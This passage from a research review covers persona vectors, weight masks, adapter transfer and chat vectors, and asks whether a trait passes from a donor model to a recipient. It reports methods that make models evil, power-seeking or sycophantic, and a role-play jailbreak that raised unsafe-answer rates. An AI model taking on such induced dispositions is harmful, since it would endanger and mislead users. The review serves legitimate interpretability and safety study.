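OLMo-3 went through three stages of post-training between the last pre-trained copy and the finished assistant. It was trained first to imitate good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. After each stage, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how far the same early vectors could still raise each trait.

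After the imitation stage, the impoliteness vectors worked less well, which makes sense if the answers the model imitated were polite. The vectors for evil, sycophancy and humour worked better than before, perhaps only because the model now gave clearer answers. Learning from pairs then weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors, and the last stage changed little. The vectors still had some effect at every stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training forms the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

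Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue for a similar picture of assistants in general. On their account, a model has to learn to simulate many characters to predict text written by and about people, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm respond when people in ordinary text show those traits, and produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers add them. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is. Even if they are right, post-training may add something as it refines the character, so the finished Assistant need not have existed in the pre-trained model.

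### Personalities found by deleting weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, tried to bring out characters without adding anything at all. They ran a small set of example answers in the voice of some character through a model and recorded how large each input to each layer was on average. They then gave every weight a score:

score = size of the weight × average size of the input it multiplies

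For each output of a layer, Ye and colleagues kept the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, often deleting 60 per cent. A weight's score is its size multiplied by its average input. Suppose an output has five weights of sizes 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. If introverted answers give average inputs of 1, 6, 2, 1 and 1, the scores are 0.5, 1.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the first two weights are kept. If extraverted answers give 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, the first and fourth are kept. They call the list of kept weights a mask, and they switch character by switching masks. For opposed characters, they also used a version that favours the weights whose scores differ most between the two.

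The table gives Llama-2-13B's percentage accuracy on a two-choice test of three behaviours. In the second column, the model could look up relevant examples.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Prompt with examples | Best mask | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 41.0 | 45.5 | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Seeking wealth | 44.0 | 50.5 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Hallucination | 58.5 | 64.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |

The masks did better than prompts but slightly worse than fine-tuning. If each choice were correct half the time, guessing would score 50, so the power-seeking result is weak.

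Ye and colleagues conclude that the personalities were already in the weights. The choice of which weights to delete can itself carry information, but this is a weak objection here because the examples can't have supplied much of the result. The rule for choosing weights is simple and doesn't take into account how the masked model behaves. It also works with few examples. On role-play questions about Sherlock Holmes, accuracy was 46.8 per cent with 20 examples and 50.8 per cent with 100.

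It is less clear that the masks isolate separate personalities. Ye and colleagues used the Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by four either-or preferences, and their masks for introverts and extraverts differed in only 1.34 per cent of entries. The masks for INFJ and INFP, two types that differ in one preference, produced middle-layer activations with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to each other but only 0.44 to the original model's. Most of the change therefore came from deleting weights, regardless of the target type, and the switch from INFJ to INFP failed. Even the best setting produced the intended type only 75 per cent of the time.

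Another test gives better evidence that particular weights matter. With the INFP mask in place, Llama-3-8B gave 15 answers on the "perceiving" side of one preference and 4 on the "judging" side. When the researchers restored the deleted weights in one part of an early layer, the balance changed to 6 and 13, close to the unmasked model's type. Those weights had evidently maintained the original character, and the new one appeared when they were deleted.

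*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that deleting so much of a model could harm its fluency or knowledge in ways that coarse tests miss. On a four-choice general knowledge test, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 37.8 per cent to 36.2 at worst. This small drop is weak evidence that the deletion was harmless, because the unmasked model's score was already not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing and had little room to fall.

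### Whether there was a trait to inherit

Beckmann and Butlin make the fullest case for evocation. They describe persona vectors as gateways to patterns of inference that the weights already contain. A vector is only a few thousand numbers, and steering adds the same numbers whatever the question is. Yet a model steered towards evil gives answers that suit the situation, proposing murder when the question involves a business rival and world domination when it involves a flaw in a computer system. The vector is too small to contain all these answers, so the knowledge behind them has to come from the weights. Beckmann and Butlin add that steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the vector has to act before the model forms its answer.

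One of Grant and colleagues' results supports them. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary conversations, but forced the training signal to push activations towards evil. The model scored 97.7 for evil, compared with 0.0 after the same training without the forcing. The evil can't have come from the conversations, which contained no evil examples. Forcing of this kind also made answers much less coherent, so the model hardly acquired a well-formed evil character.

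The reply is that a disposition nobody has activated is not yet a character trait. Most actors can play a murderer, and we don't call them murderous. The assistant could already write an evil answer if told to, but it gave one to a user asking for ordinary advice only after the graft. Beckmann and Butlin's own definition of a persona also supports this, since it requires a stable profile that can be recognised again, and they allow that many of the characters a model can play don't have one.

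A defender of evocation could answer that a disposition doesn't have to show, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. That is true, but which disposition something has depends on what would trigger it. Fragile things break under ordinary knocks, and we wouldn't call a steel bar fragile just because a hydraulic press can snap it. Likewise, a cruel person is cruel without being instructed to be. An assistant that is cruel only on instruction has a different trait, a disposition to play the parts people give it.

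I think both sides are partly right, and they disagree partly over the word "trait". For persona vectors, there is strong evidence that nearly all the content of evil answers comes from the recipient, which supports evocation. But the graft does affect when that content becomes part of the recipient's character, which supports the reply. The recipient can therefore gain a trait without inheriting it from anyone. To find inheritance, researchers would have to take a direction from a model with a different history and look for that model's peculiarities in the recipient.

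## Moving adapters and trait directions to a different model family

A test of inheritance needs models with separate histories. Models from different families meet this requirement, but adding one family's task vector to another family's weights doesn't work. Sun and colleagues moved personality vectors into Korean and Chinese models, but those models shared a Llama base with the donors. Between unrelated models, researchers have to translate the graft, teach the skill again, or use the donor's adapter only as a starting point for training. These methods preserve different amounts of what the donor had.

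### A task vector at the wrong address

Take a tiny network that scores how warmly to answer a message. It receives two numbers, one for the praise in the message and one for the rudeness. Hidden unit 1 passes on the praise, hidden unit 2 passes on the rudeness, and the output weights are (2, −3):

score = 2 · praise − 3 · rudeness

If we swap the two units along with their attached weights, unit 1 passes on the rudeness, unit 2 passes on the praise, and the output weights become (−3, 2). The new network gives every message the same score as the original.

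Suppose a team fine-tunes the original network to respond more strongly to praise, and its output weights change to (4, −3). The task vector is (2, 0). Adding it to the swapped network gives

(−3, 2) + (2, 0) = (−1, 2)

The swapped network scores praise exactly as it did before, but it penalizes rudeness much less. A message with rudeness 3 and no praise used to score −9 and now scores −3. Swapping the task vector as well, to (0, 2), would have produced the intended weights, (−3, 4).

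Real models from different families are harder to match because separate training doesn't leave them as reordered copies of each other. Their activations may also differ in size. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, worked with two Gemma models whose activations contain 2,304 and 3,584 numbers per token, so a direction from one can't be added to the other. The scale of those numbers can differ too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each number in the activations varied among texts with the same label. The average variance was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a vector long enough to steer the Llama would barely affect the Gemma.

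### Projecting an adapter onto other weights

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, try to translate an adapter using only the two models' weights, with no training and no data. They rely on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions. An input along one direction of a pair comes out along its partner, and the pairs are ranked by how much the matrix stretches the input. The method has three steps:

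1. For each matrix that the adapter changes, find the 320 strongest pairs in the donor's base model and in the recipient.
2. Fit linear maps that turn the donor's directions into the recipient's.
3. Use the aligned directions to project the adapter into the recipient's matrix.

For example, if the adapter links the donor's third strongest input direction to its strongest output direction, the translated adapter should link the same-ranked directions in the recipient. But the third strongest input direction may not have the same function in both models.

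The published formula doesn't quite implement this idea. A linear map can send any 320 independent directions to any others, so the fit in step 2 is always perfect and the "aligned" directions are simply the recipient's own. Step 3 keeps the part of the donor's numbers that lies along those directions, without converting the numbers first. Keeping all the directions would give raw addition. The formula's matrix products are also defined only when both matrices have the same size, so the experiments, which include models of different widths, presumably used a different version.

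Xia and colleagues tested four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. They report an average relative gain of 0.848 per cent from transferred adapters and 0.976 per cent from adapters trained on the recipient. However, the sixteen gains their table lists for each method average about 0.67 per cent for transfer and 1.32 per cent for training, which would mean transfer produced about half the gain of training. Two results on the harder science test, 5.26 per cent for Gemma and 3.32 per cent for Llama, account for four fifths of the total gain from transfer. Twelve of the other fourteen transfer results were within 0.3 per cent of zero.

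They also compared the method with simply resizing the adapter's matrices to fit, using an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

| Adapter in LLaMA-3.2-3B | Harder science test (%) | Easier science test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 82.6 |
| Resized | 68.2 | 83.2 |
| Cross-LoRA | 70.7 | 83.3 |
| Trained on the recipient | 70.8 | 82.3 |

Alignment helped on the harder test, but resizing did just as well on the easier one. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models with similar designs. Their results don't clearly support this, since a Gemma adapter improved the Llama model by 2.63 per cent despite Gemma's different design, while an adapter from Qwen2.5-3B, whose design is closer to Llama's, made it slightly worse.

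Work on image generators gives better evidence that projection can transfer an adapter's content, though only between related models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. LoRA-X confines the adapter to the donor's main directions during training, so that all of it can be projected later. ProLoRA takes an ordinary adapter, separates the part within the donor's main directions from the part outside them, and projects each into the corresponding space in the recipient.

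One ProLoRA experiment moved adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. The adapters had been trained on pictures of particular subjects, such as a dog or a backpack, each given a made-up name in the prompts. On a measure of image similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter, 0.501 with one transferred by ProLoRA and 0.539 with one trained on SSD-1B itself. Copying the adapter unchanged into matching layers scored 0.475, which achieved about two thirds of the gain from training, so most of the success came from how closely the two models are related.

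Even so, the information about this particular dog must have come from the donor's adapter. SSD-1B could draw dogs, but its weights could hardly have encoded what this one looked like or what its made-up name meant. Those details identify the donor's contribution, much as pigment identified the donor's cells in the newt embryos.

### Teaching the skill again

Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, move a skill between families by having the donor teach it:

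1. While training the donor's adapter, train a filter to tell the real questions from imitations.
2. Show the recipient five real examples and have it write more questions like them.
3. Keep the questions that the filter takes for real ones.
4. Have the donor answer them, with its adapter in place.
5. Train a new adapter on the recipient to give the same answers.

This isn't strictly a graft, because the recipient trains on examples. Here are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

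| Test | Donor and recipient | Donor with adapter | Recipient before | Recipient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning | Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | 43.3 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Hard reasoning | Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | 43.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| Academic knowledge | Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | 45.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| Writing code | Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | 27.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| School mathematics | Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | 19.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 |
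| School mathematics | Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B | 14.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 |

On hard reasoning, teaching worked at least as well across families as within one, so it doesn't require related models. But the mathematics results make it doubtful that the skill came from the donor, because a donor that answered 15 per cent of the problems correctly improved a recipient that already answered 41 per cent. The donor may have shown the recipient what the task required, and the recipient then applied its own ability.

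One could test this by training the recipient on its own answers to its own questions. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the questions in the transfer between the two Llama models. When Wikipedia passages replaced the questions, the recipient scored 37.3 per cent, no better than before training. It scored 39.8 per cent with only the five real examples, 42.0 with unfiltered questions and 43.4 with the full method. So the gain depended heavily on the questions, which the recipient had written.

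Re-teaching can also change how a model stores the skill. In one transfer from Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B, the donor had a LoRA adapter and the recipient learned through prompt tuning, which trains a few numbers placed before the text and leaves the model's weights alone. The recipient scored 44.0 per cent on hard reasoning, compared with 43.6 when it learned a LoRA adapter too. With prompt tuning, the recipient keeps none of the donor's trained numbers, and its own are added to the input rather than to the weights. Passing the skill from Llama-2-7B through Llama-2-13B to Gemma-7B also did no harm. Gemma-7B scored 45.0 per cent this way, compared with 44.1 when Llama-2-7B taught it directly using the same filter.

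Training on the donor's answers could still pass on the donor's characteristic mistakes, because the recipient learns to reproduce those answers whether or not they are correct. Accuracy scores can't show whether this happened. One would have to compare the wrong answers of the donor and the trained recipient with those the recipient gave before this training.

### Starting from a foreign adapter

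In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an adapter from another model only as a starting point for training. Despite its name, this method isn't strictly a graft either. The donor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the recipient is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a closely related model that can also process images.

An adapter P·Q has a part that reads the activations, Q, and a part that writes the result, P. The same text produces different activations in the recipient, so Q reads the wrong inputs. Dinh and colleagues ran 461 short texts through both models and fitted a linear map M for each kind of input, so that

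M · recipient's activation ≈ donor's activation

They then replaced Q with Q·M. In the tiny network above, M would swap the two numbers back into their original order, changing the task vector from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the correction needed. The method leaves P unchanged, which assumes that a layer's outputs mean the same thing in both models. This assumption is reasonable for two versions of Qwen2.5, but a different model family would need a second map for the outputs.

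For each of ten text tasks, such as rating reviews or recognising emotions, the researchers chose an adapter from a library of 28 by matching descriptions. They then trained it on the recipient model for eight passes through at most 3,000 examples. Average accuracy was 83.3 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for adapters that started from random numbers. The largest gain was 4.6 points, and accuracy fell by about one point on one task, which was to judge whether a suggested sentiment for a tweet was correct. The same donor adapter improved accuracy by 1.5 points when the task was to name the sentiment directly, so its contribution was fairly narrow.

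These gains don't show that the translation worked. The foreign adapters often differed in size from the randomly started ones, and Dinh and colleagues didn't test the foreign adapters without M. Training can also move the adapter's numbers far from their starting values. At most, the donor gave the recipient a head start, and the recipient's own examples determined what it finally learned.

### Translating a direction of activity

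Steering vectors are easier to translate than adapters because they only write to the activations. Researchers run the same ordinary texts through both models and fit a map from the donor's activations to the recipient's:

recipient's activation ≈ M · donor's activation + b

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant b cancels:

(M·h₁ + b) − (M·h₂ + b) = M·(h₁ − h₂)

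The translated vector is M·v. Researchers can fit the map M on texts unrelated to the trait, so M can't learn the trait from them.

Bello and colleagues translated directions within one family, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. A translated direction for dogs made the larger model mention a dog-catcher and a puppy in a passage about something else. They also tested multiple-choice questions about how the model describes itself, such as whether it works better in secret. On most of these tasks, the effects of the translated directions correlated highly with those of the larger model's own directions. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025), working independently, mostly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones. Oozeer and colleagues also trained their map on the data used to derive the steering vectors, so the map could have learned something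 about the behaviour itself.

Other ways of building the map also work. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers among Llama 3 models and among GPT-2 models using a map between their output vocabularies. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions translated by a map that mainly rotates them scored 5.6 points below the recipient's own directions on a measure of how well steering brings out the concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a pure rotation kept 85 per cent of the effect of the best linear map. Rotations preserve angles, so the models must arrange many concepts at similar angles to one another.

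Transfer between model families is the most demanding test. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to move directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to the other two. They compared each translated direction with the recipient's own, setting the strengths so that both changed the recipient's predictions on neutral text equally. This prevented a direction from seeming more effective only because it was applied more strongly. The translated directions had between 44 and 93 per cent of the effect of the recipient's own, although the maps explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variance on the texts used for these concepts.

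Truthfulness here means favouring true answers over false ones, and sentiment means favouring positive words, so neither is much of a character trait. A third direction comes closer because it made the models more likely to admit they didn't know an answer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered each model with its own version of this direction, the model replaced 18 to 44 per cent of its uncertain wrong answers with admissions that it didn't know. Directions translated from another family achieved 30 to 79 per cent of that improvement.

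A trait direction can therefore work across model families, but the comparison that shows this also favours evocation. Each recipient had its own direction for the same behaviour, and it usually worked better than the donor's. The donor's direction seems to have given the approximate location of something already in the recipient.

### What translation leaves behind

A map fitted in this way also tends to discard the donor's peculiarities. Suppose the donor's activation has one number for warmth and another for a habit of quoting proverbs, and that the two vary independently in the texts used to fit the map. The recipient has a single number, which is always twice the donor's warmth. The fitted map is then (2, 0), and a donor direction of (3, 1), mostly warmth with some proverbs, becomes

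2 · 3 + 0 · 1 = 6

The donor's warmth transfers to the recipient, but its proverbs don't. In general, the best linear prediction of the recipient's activations from the donor's gives little weight to donor features that have no counterpart in the recipient. Yet these features would be the clearest sign of inheritance if they did transfer.

Trait directions probably contain some features that are specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested directions for ten traits, such as emotions and preferences for animals. Steering a model with its own direction for a trait helped it predict text that expressed the trait, but the improvement was more reliable when the same model had written the text. The paper attributes this difference to a model-specific part of each direction.

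What the models have in common may come largely from language. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a rigid map to carry 171 emotion directions from one setting to another, fitting the map on some emotions and testing it on the rest. The typical translated direction had a cosine of 0.972 with its target. But a simple comparison based on word counts, with no map, identified the right emotion just as often, in about 88 per cent of cases. Models may relate sadness to grief in similar ways because their texts use similar words for the two emotions, regardless of each model's temperament.

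### Incompatible, but not rejected

Raw addition resembles a tissue transplant in that it works better between close relatives and may fail between unrelated models. But the failure differs from tissue rejection, because a language model has no defence comparable to the immune system, which recognises foreign tissue and attacks it. The model computes with whatever numbers researchers add. In the tiny network, the foreign task vector worked at full strength in the wrong place, as if a surgeon had connected a nerve to the wrong muscle.

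Transplant doctors usually suppress the patient's immune system so that the body tolerates the organ, whereas Cross-LoRA and the maps between activations change the graft and not the recipient's weights. The partial success of these methods suggests that much of the incompatibility between families comes from differences in how the models arrange their weights and activations, not from a conflict between their skills or characters.

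Raw addition works only between models with a common ancestor. A translated direction needs only a recipient that already has something corresponding to the trait. That is enough to evoke the trait, but a transplant would require more, because the donor would have to supply content the recipient lacked and the recipient would have to accommodate it.

### The donor's trait, a copy or a new one

A model that supplies a task vector keeps its own trait, so even a sibling model receives at most a copy. It is harder to tell whether the recipient has a copy or a new trait of the same kind. Two people can both be stubborn without either having got it from the other, and a pupil may become patient under a patient teacher but in her own way.

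One reasonable test is whether changing details of the donor's trait would change the same details in the recipient. A photocopy passes this test because altering a word in the original alters it in the copy, while a doorbell fails because it makes the same chime whoever presses it.

ProLoRA's adapters for particular subjects come closest to showing that the recipient inherits the donor's specific details, since an adapter trained on a different dog should make the recipient draw a different dog. Re-teaching could also show this if the donor's mistakes appeared in the recipient's answers. With GRAFT, the recipient's own training examples may overwrite the donor's details. Translated directions show only coarse inheritance. Using a truthfulness direction instead of a sentiment direction changes what the recipient does, but the experiments don't show whether it takes on the donor's particular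 way of being truthful.

Parfit's wider standard of continuity accepts any reliable cause, so it wouldn't rule out any of these methods merely for being indirect. The important question is how much of a trait's detail they preserve. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted one evil vector from OLMo-3 using dialogues and another using descriptions, and the two produced different sorts of villain. Translating both vectors into a Gemma model would make a good test. If the villains still differed, Gemma would have copied a version of the trait from OLMo-3, whereas if both vectors produced the same villain, that version of the trait would have come from Gemma itself.

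## Moving an assistant's whole post-training to another model

Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse some requests and describe itself as an AI. A single task vector contains all these changes, and researchers have added the whole vector to other models. This transfers far more than a single skill or trait, so it is the best candidate so far for a partial merger. It also makes it harder to say who, if anyone, the graft has changed.

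### The chat vector

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, came as a pre-trained model and as a chat model that worked mainly in English. A team that wanted a Chinese assistant would usually train the pre-trained model further on Chinese text, then repeat the post-training in Chinese. That includes a costly stage in which human judgements of answers guide reinforcement learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, replaced the repetition with a subtraction and an addition:

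chat vector = Llama 2 Chat − Llama 2

Chinese assistant = Llama 2 further trained on Chinese + chat vector

The main recipient had 13 billion weights and had been trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. In the earlier notation, this is the graft with a = 1 and b = 1, except that r is now the effect of more pre-training instead of fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues compared the graft with ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers written by GPT-4. They also tried the reverse order, putting the chat model itself through the Chinese training and the fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each version's answers out of 10 on 80 translated questions, using its own answers as the standard. GPT-3.5 judged the safety of answers to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, three of which appear here.

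| Version | Quality (out of 10) | Unsafe on insults (%) | Unsafe on discrimination (%) | Unsafe on crime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Chinese training plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Chinese training, fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Chat model, then Chinese training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 |

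The grafted model did better than the fine-tuned one on all four measures, although it had no fine-tuning on Chinese instructions. This is more convincing because GPT-4 was the judge, and it should if anything favour the fine-tuned model, which was trained on GPT-4's answers. On Chinese-LLaMA, a second recipient with better fine-tuning of its own, the graft scored 7.07, below fine-tuning's 7.58, but the two together scored 7.86. The first grafted model still gave unsafe answers 23.0 per cent of the time when prompts presented a harmful request as role-play, about half the fine-tuned model's rate of 46.6 per cent.

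The last row of the table uses the same chat training, Chinese text and fine-tuning as the row above it, but applies them in sequence. Later training seems to have erased some of what the chat model had learned, whereas addition restored it in full. In one test dialogue, a user asked the assistant to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The version trained in sequence forgot it, while the grafted version remembered it, even though its Chinese fine-tuning contained only single exchanges. Although this is only one dialogue, it suggests that the graft transferred an ability to keep track of a conversation and that the recipient could use it in Chinese.

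In a smaller version of the experiment, using models with 7 billion weights, the grafted model nearly matched the donor in English and kept the recipient's advantage in Chinese. On the English questions, the recipient, which had been fine-tuned on Chinese, scored 1.64, the grafted model 7.04 and the donor 7.91. On the Chinese questions, the three scored 6.33, 6.58 and 5.23. Huang and colleagues also report that the grafted model lost no knowledge, but their test can't show this because all versions scored between 25.9 and 27.3 per cent, close to what guessing gives on four-choice questions.

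### English refusals from a Chinese assistant

As a side effect, the graft made the model answer in Chinese less often, which is good evidence of where the graft's content came from. With the full chat vector added, Chinese-LLaMA answered ordinary Chinese questions in Chinese only 65.0 per cent of the time, and safety prompts only 20.9 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned version without the graft answered both sets in Chinese every time.

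The recipient could already write English because it descends from Llama 2, but the habit of answering Chinese requests in English comes from the donor, which did the same in the test dialogue. This habit is unrelated to refusing as such. If the chat vector had only activated the recipient's own readiness to refuse, there would be little reason for its refusals to be in English so much more often than its other answers. The vector transferred a peculiarity of the donor along with the trait, just as pigment was transferred in the newt experiment.

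Halving the vector made the replies Chinese again, but its effect on quality and safety depended on the recipient. The fine-tuned version of Chinese-LLaMA already behaved like an assistant, so it needed less from the donor. It kept its quality (7.89 out of 10) and gave unsafe answers to at most 1.5 per cent of prompts in any category. The version without fine-tuning fell in quality from 7.07 to 4.61, and its share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 per cent.

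This resembles what Parfit expected of fusion. The recipient's command of Chinese and the donor's way of dealing with requests don't conflict, and both survived. Their reply languages do conflict, and the outcome depended on how strongly the donor's side was represented. In Parfit's account, two opposed likings leave one weaker liking, whereas here the model replied sometimes in one language and sometimes in the other.

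The donor's way of talking about itself may also have transferred. Huang and colleagues print answers to three awkward requests, about bank passwords, swear words and illegal drugs. The recipient with both fine-tuning and the chat vector introduced itself as an AI each time before declining. With the chat vector alone it declined without the introduction, and with fine-tuning alone it didn't decline. Three examples are too few to show whether the self-description came from the donor or from the fine-tuning, and it may have required both.

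### From one version of a model to the next

A newer use of the same arithmetic moves post-training between successive versions of a model, so that developers don't have to repeat it after each new round of pre-training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, did this in both directions between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. The table lists each graft beside the assistant that supplied its vector.

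| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.0 assistant | 3.0 vector in 3.1 | 3.1 vector in 3.0 | Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.1 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 28.8 | 29.9 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.5 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge | 64.9 | 65.1 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions | 76.6 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

Before the graft, the pre-trained models followed instructions only about 35 per cent of the time, so the vectors clearly reproduced most of the effect of post-training. The most informative row is competition mathematics, where the two finished assistants differ by 21.5 points. The vector from 3.0 brought Llama 3.1 to within about a point of the finished 3.0 assistant, far below the finished 3.1 assistant. The vector from 3.1 took Llama 3.0 about three quarters of the way up to the finished 3.1 assistant.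 Since the two pre-trained models score within two points of each other on every test, the gap between the grafts must come mainly from the vectors.

That counts against the simplest form of evocation, in which any post-training would bring out the same ability. A defender of evocation could answer that the newer vector is just better at drawing out what both models already know, but the amount drawn out would still depend on the donor.

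The method can also do the reverse of the chat vector and add a language to an assistant. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 assistant on Turkish and added the resulting vector to the 3.1 assistant. Accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, matching the donor's score. For Sinhala, where the recipient already scored higher than the donor, the graft changed the score by less than a point.

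To find out when such transfers fail, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from general pre-training. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a later stage with more selective data, including material on science and mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting vectors to the others. These are the scores on school mathematics, in per cent:

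| Vector added | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
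| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5 did about as well as the recipient's own fine-tuning. But a vector from checkpoint 1 lowered checkpoint 5's score from 65.5 to 19.6 per cent, even though checkpoint 5 is its direct descendant. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when a straight line between the two sets of weights stays within a region of good models. So a common ancestor is not enough if the weights of one model have since moved too far.

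Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Lin and colleagues also added the complete post-training of the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3. Its score for following instructions rose from 15.7 to 68.3 per cent, a gain of 52.6 points, exactly the gain the same post-training had given the finished model (from 23.0 to 75.6). In school mathematics the gains were 15.8 and 18.1 points. So the post-training added nearly the same amount to both models, and their final scores depended on their starting scores. Yet a vector from mathematics fine-tuning alone, taken from checkpoint 5, did not improve checkpoint 3.

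Adding the full post-training to a very immature checkpoint failed completely. The model's instruction-following score stayed near 13 per cent, and its general knowledge score fell from 25.0 per cent, the level of guessing, to about 1.4 per cent, presumably because it had stopped giving answers in a form that the test could score. A model needs a fair command of language and some knowledge before it can take on an assistant's manner.

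There is also some evidence that recipients can keep learning after a graft, even a harmful one. After further fine-tuning, the recipient that had dropped to 19.6 per cent reached 78.6, slightly above the 75.5 it reached with no graft. On two sets of mathematical word problems outside the training data, one grafted and retrained model did about as well as a model with ordinary fine-tuning. So these models pass the part of Ryle's test that concerns further learning.

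### A merger on unequal terms

Whether the result is a merger depends on which dispositions one counts. In Huang and colleagues' work, the recipient supplied the grafted model's Chinese, and the donor supplied nearly all of its conduct in conversation, since a pre-trained model has no settled way of dealing with a user. Lin and colleagues' Llama recipients contributed even less that was distinctive, because Llama 3.0 and 3.1 were almost alike before post-training. If only the differences count, the grafted Llama model is close to a copy of its donor.

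The strongest case for a merger is the Chinese model that was fine-tuned before it received the chat vector. It had already learned one assistant's manner from GPT-4's answers, and the vector added another. In both of Huang and colleagues' recipients, combining fine-tuning with the chat vector scored higher than either alone. But the two manners had much in common, and the main difference to reconcile was the choice of language.

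Evocation is still a partial explanation here. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines a character that the pre-trained model can already simulate. Beckmann and Butlin mention supporting work in which researchers steered pre-trained models along a direction taken from finished assistants, which brought out helpful human characters. The recipient may well have had the basis for an assistant character already, but it lacked this donor's level of skill in competition mathematics and its habit of refusing in English.

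### Who the individual might be

It matters more what "the model" refers to when a graft supplies a whole manner of speaking and refusing than when it only improves arithmetic. Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates for the individual associated with a language model. They think there is enough evidence of mind-like states to make the question worth asking, though they don't claim that such models have minds. They point out that even someone who attributes beliefs and desires to a model only as a useful fiction has to say what the beliefs belong to.

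One candidate is the model itself, an architecture with a particular set of weights. The weights persist from one conversation to the next, which counts in its favour. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that a model in this sense is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies so much between settings that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware isn't a better candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from machines in different cities, and one machine may serve many conversations at once.

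A second candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs one conversation, on whatever hardware. The case for it rests on what passes between tokens. For each token, the attention layers store lists of numbers that later tokens can search and draw on. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

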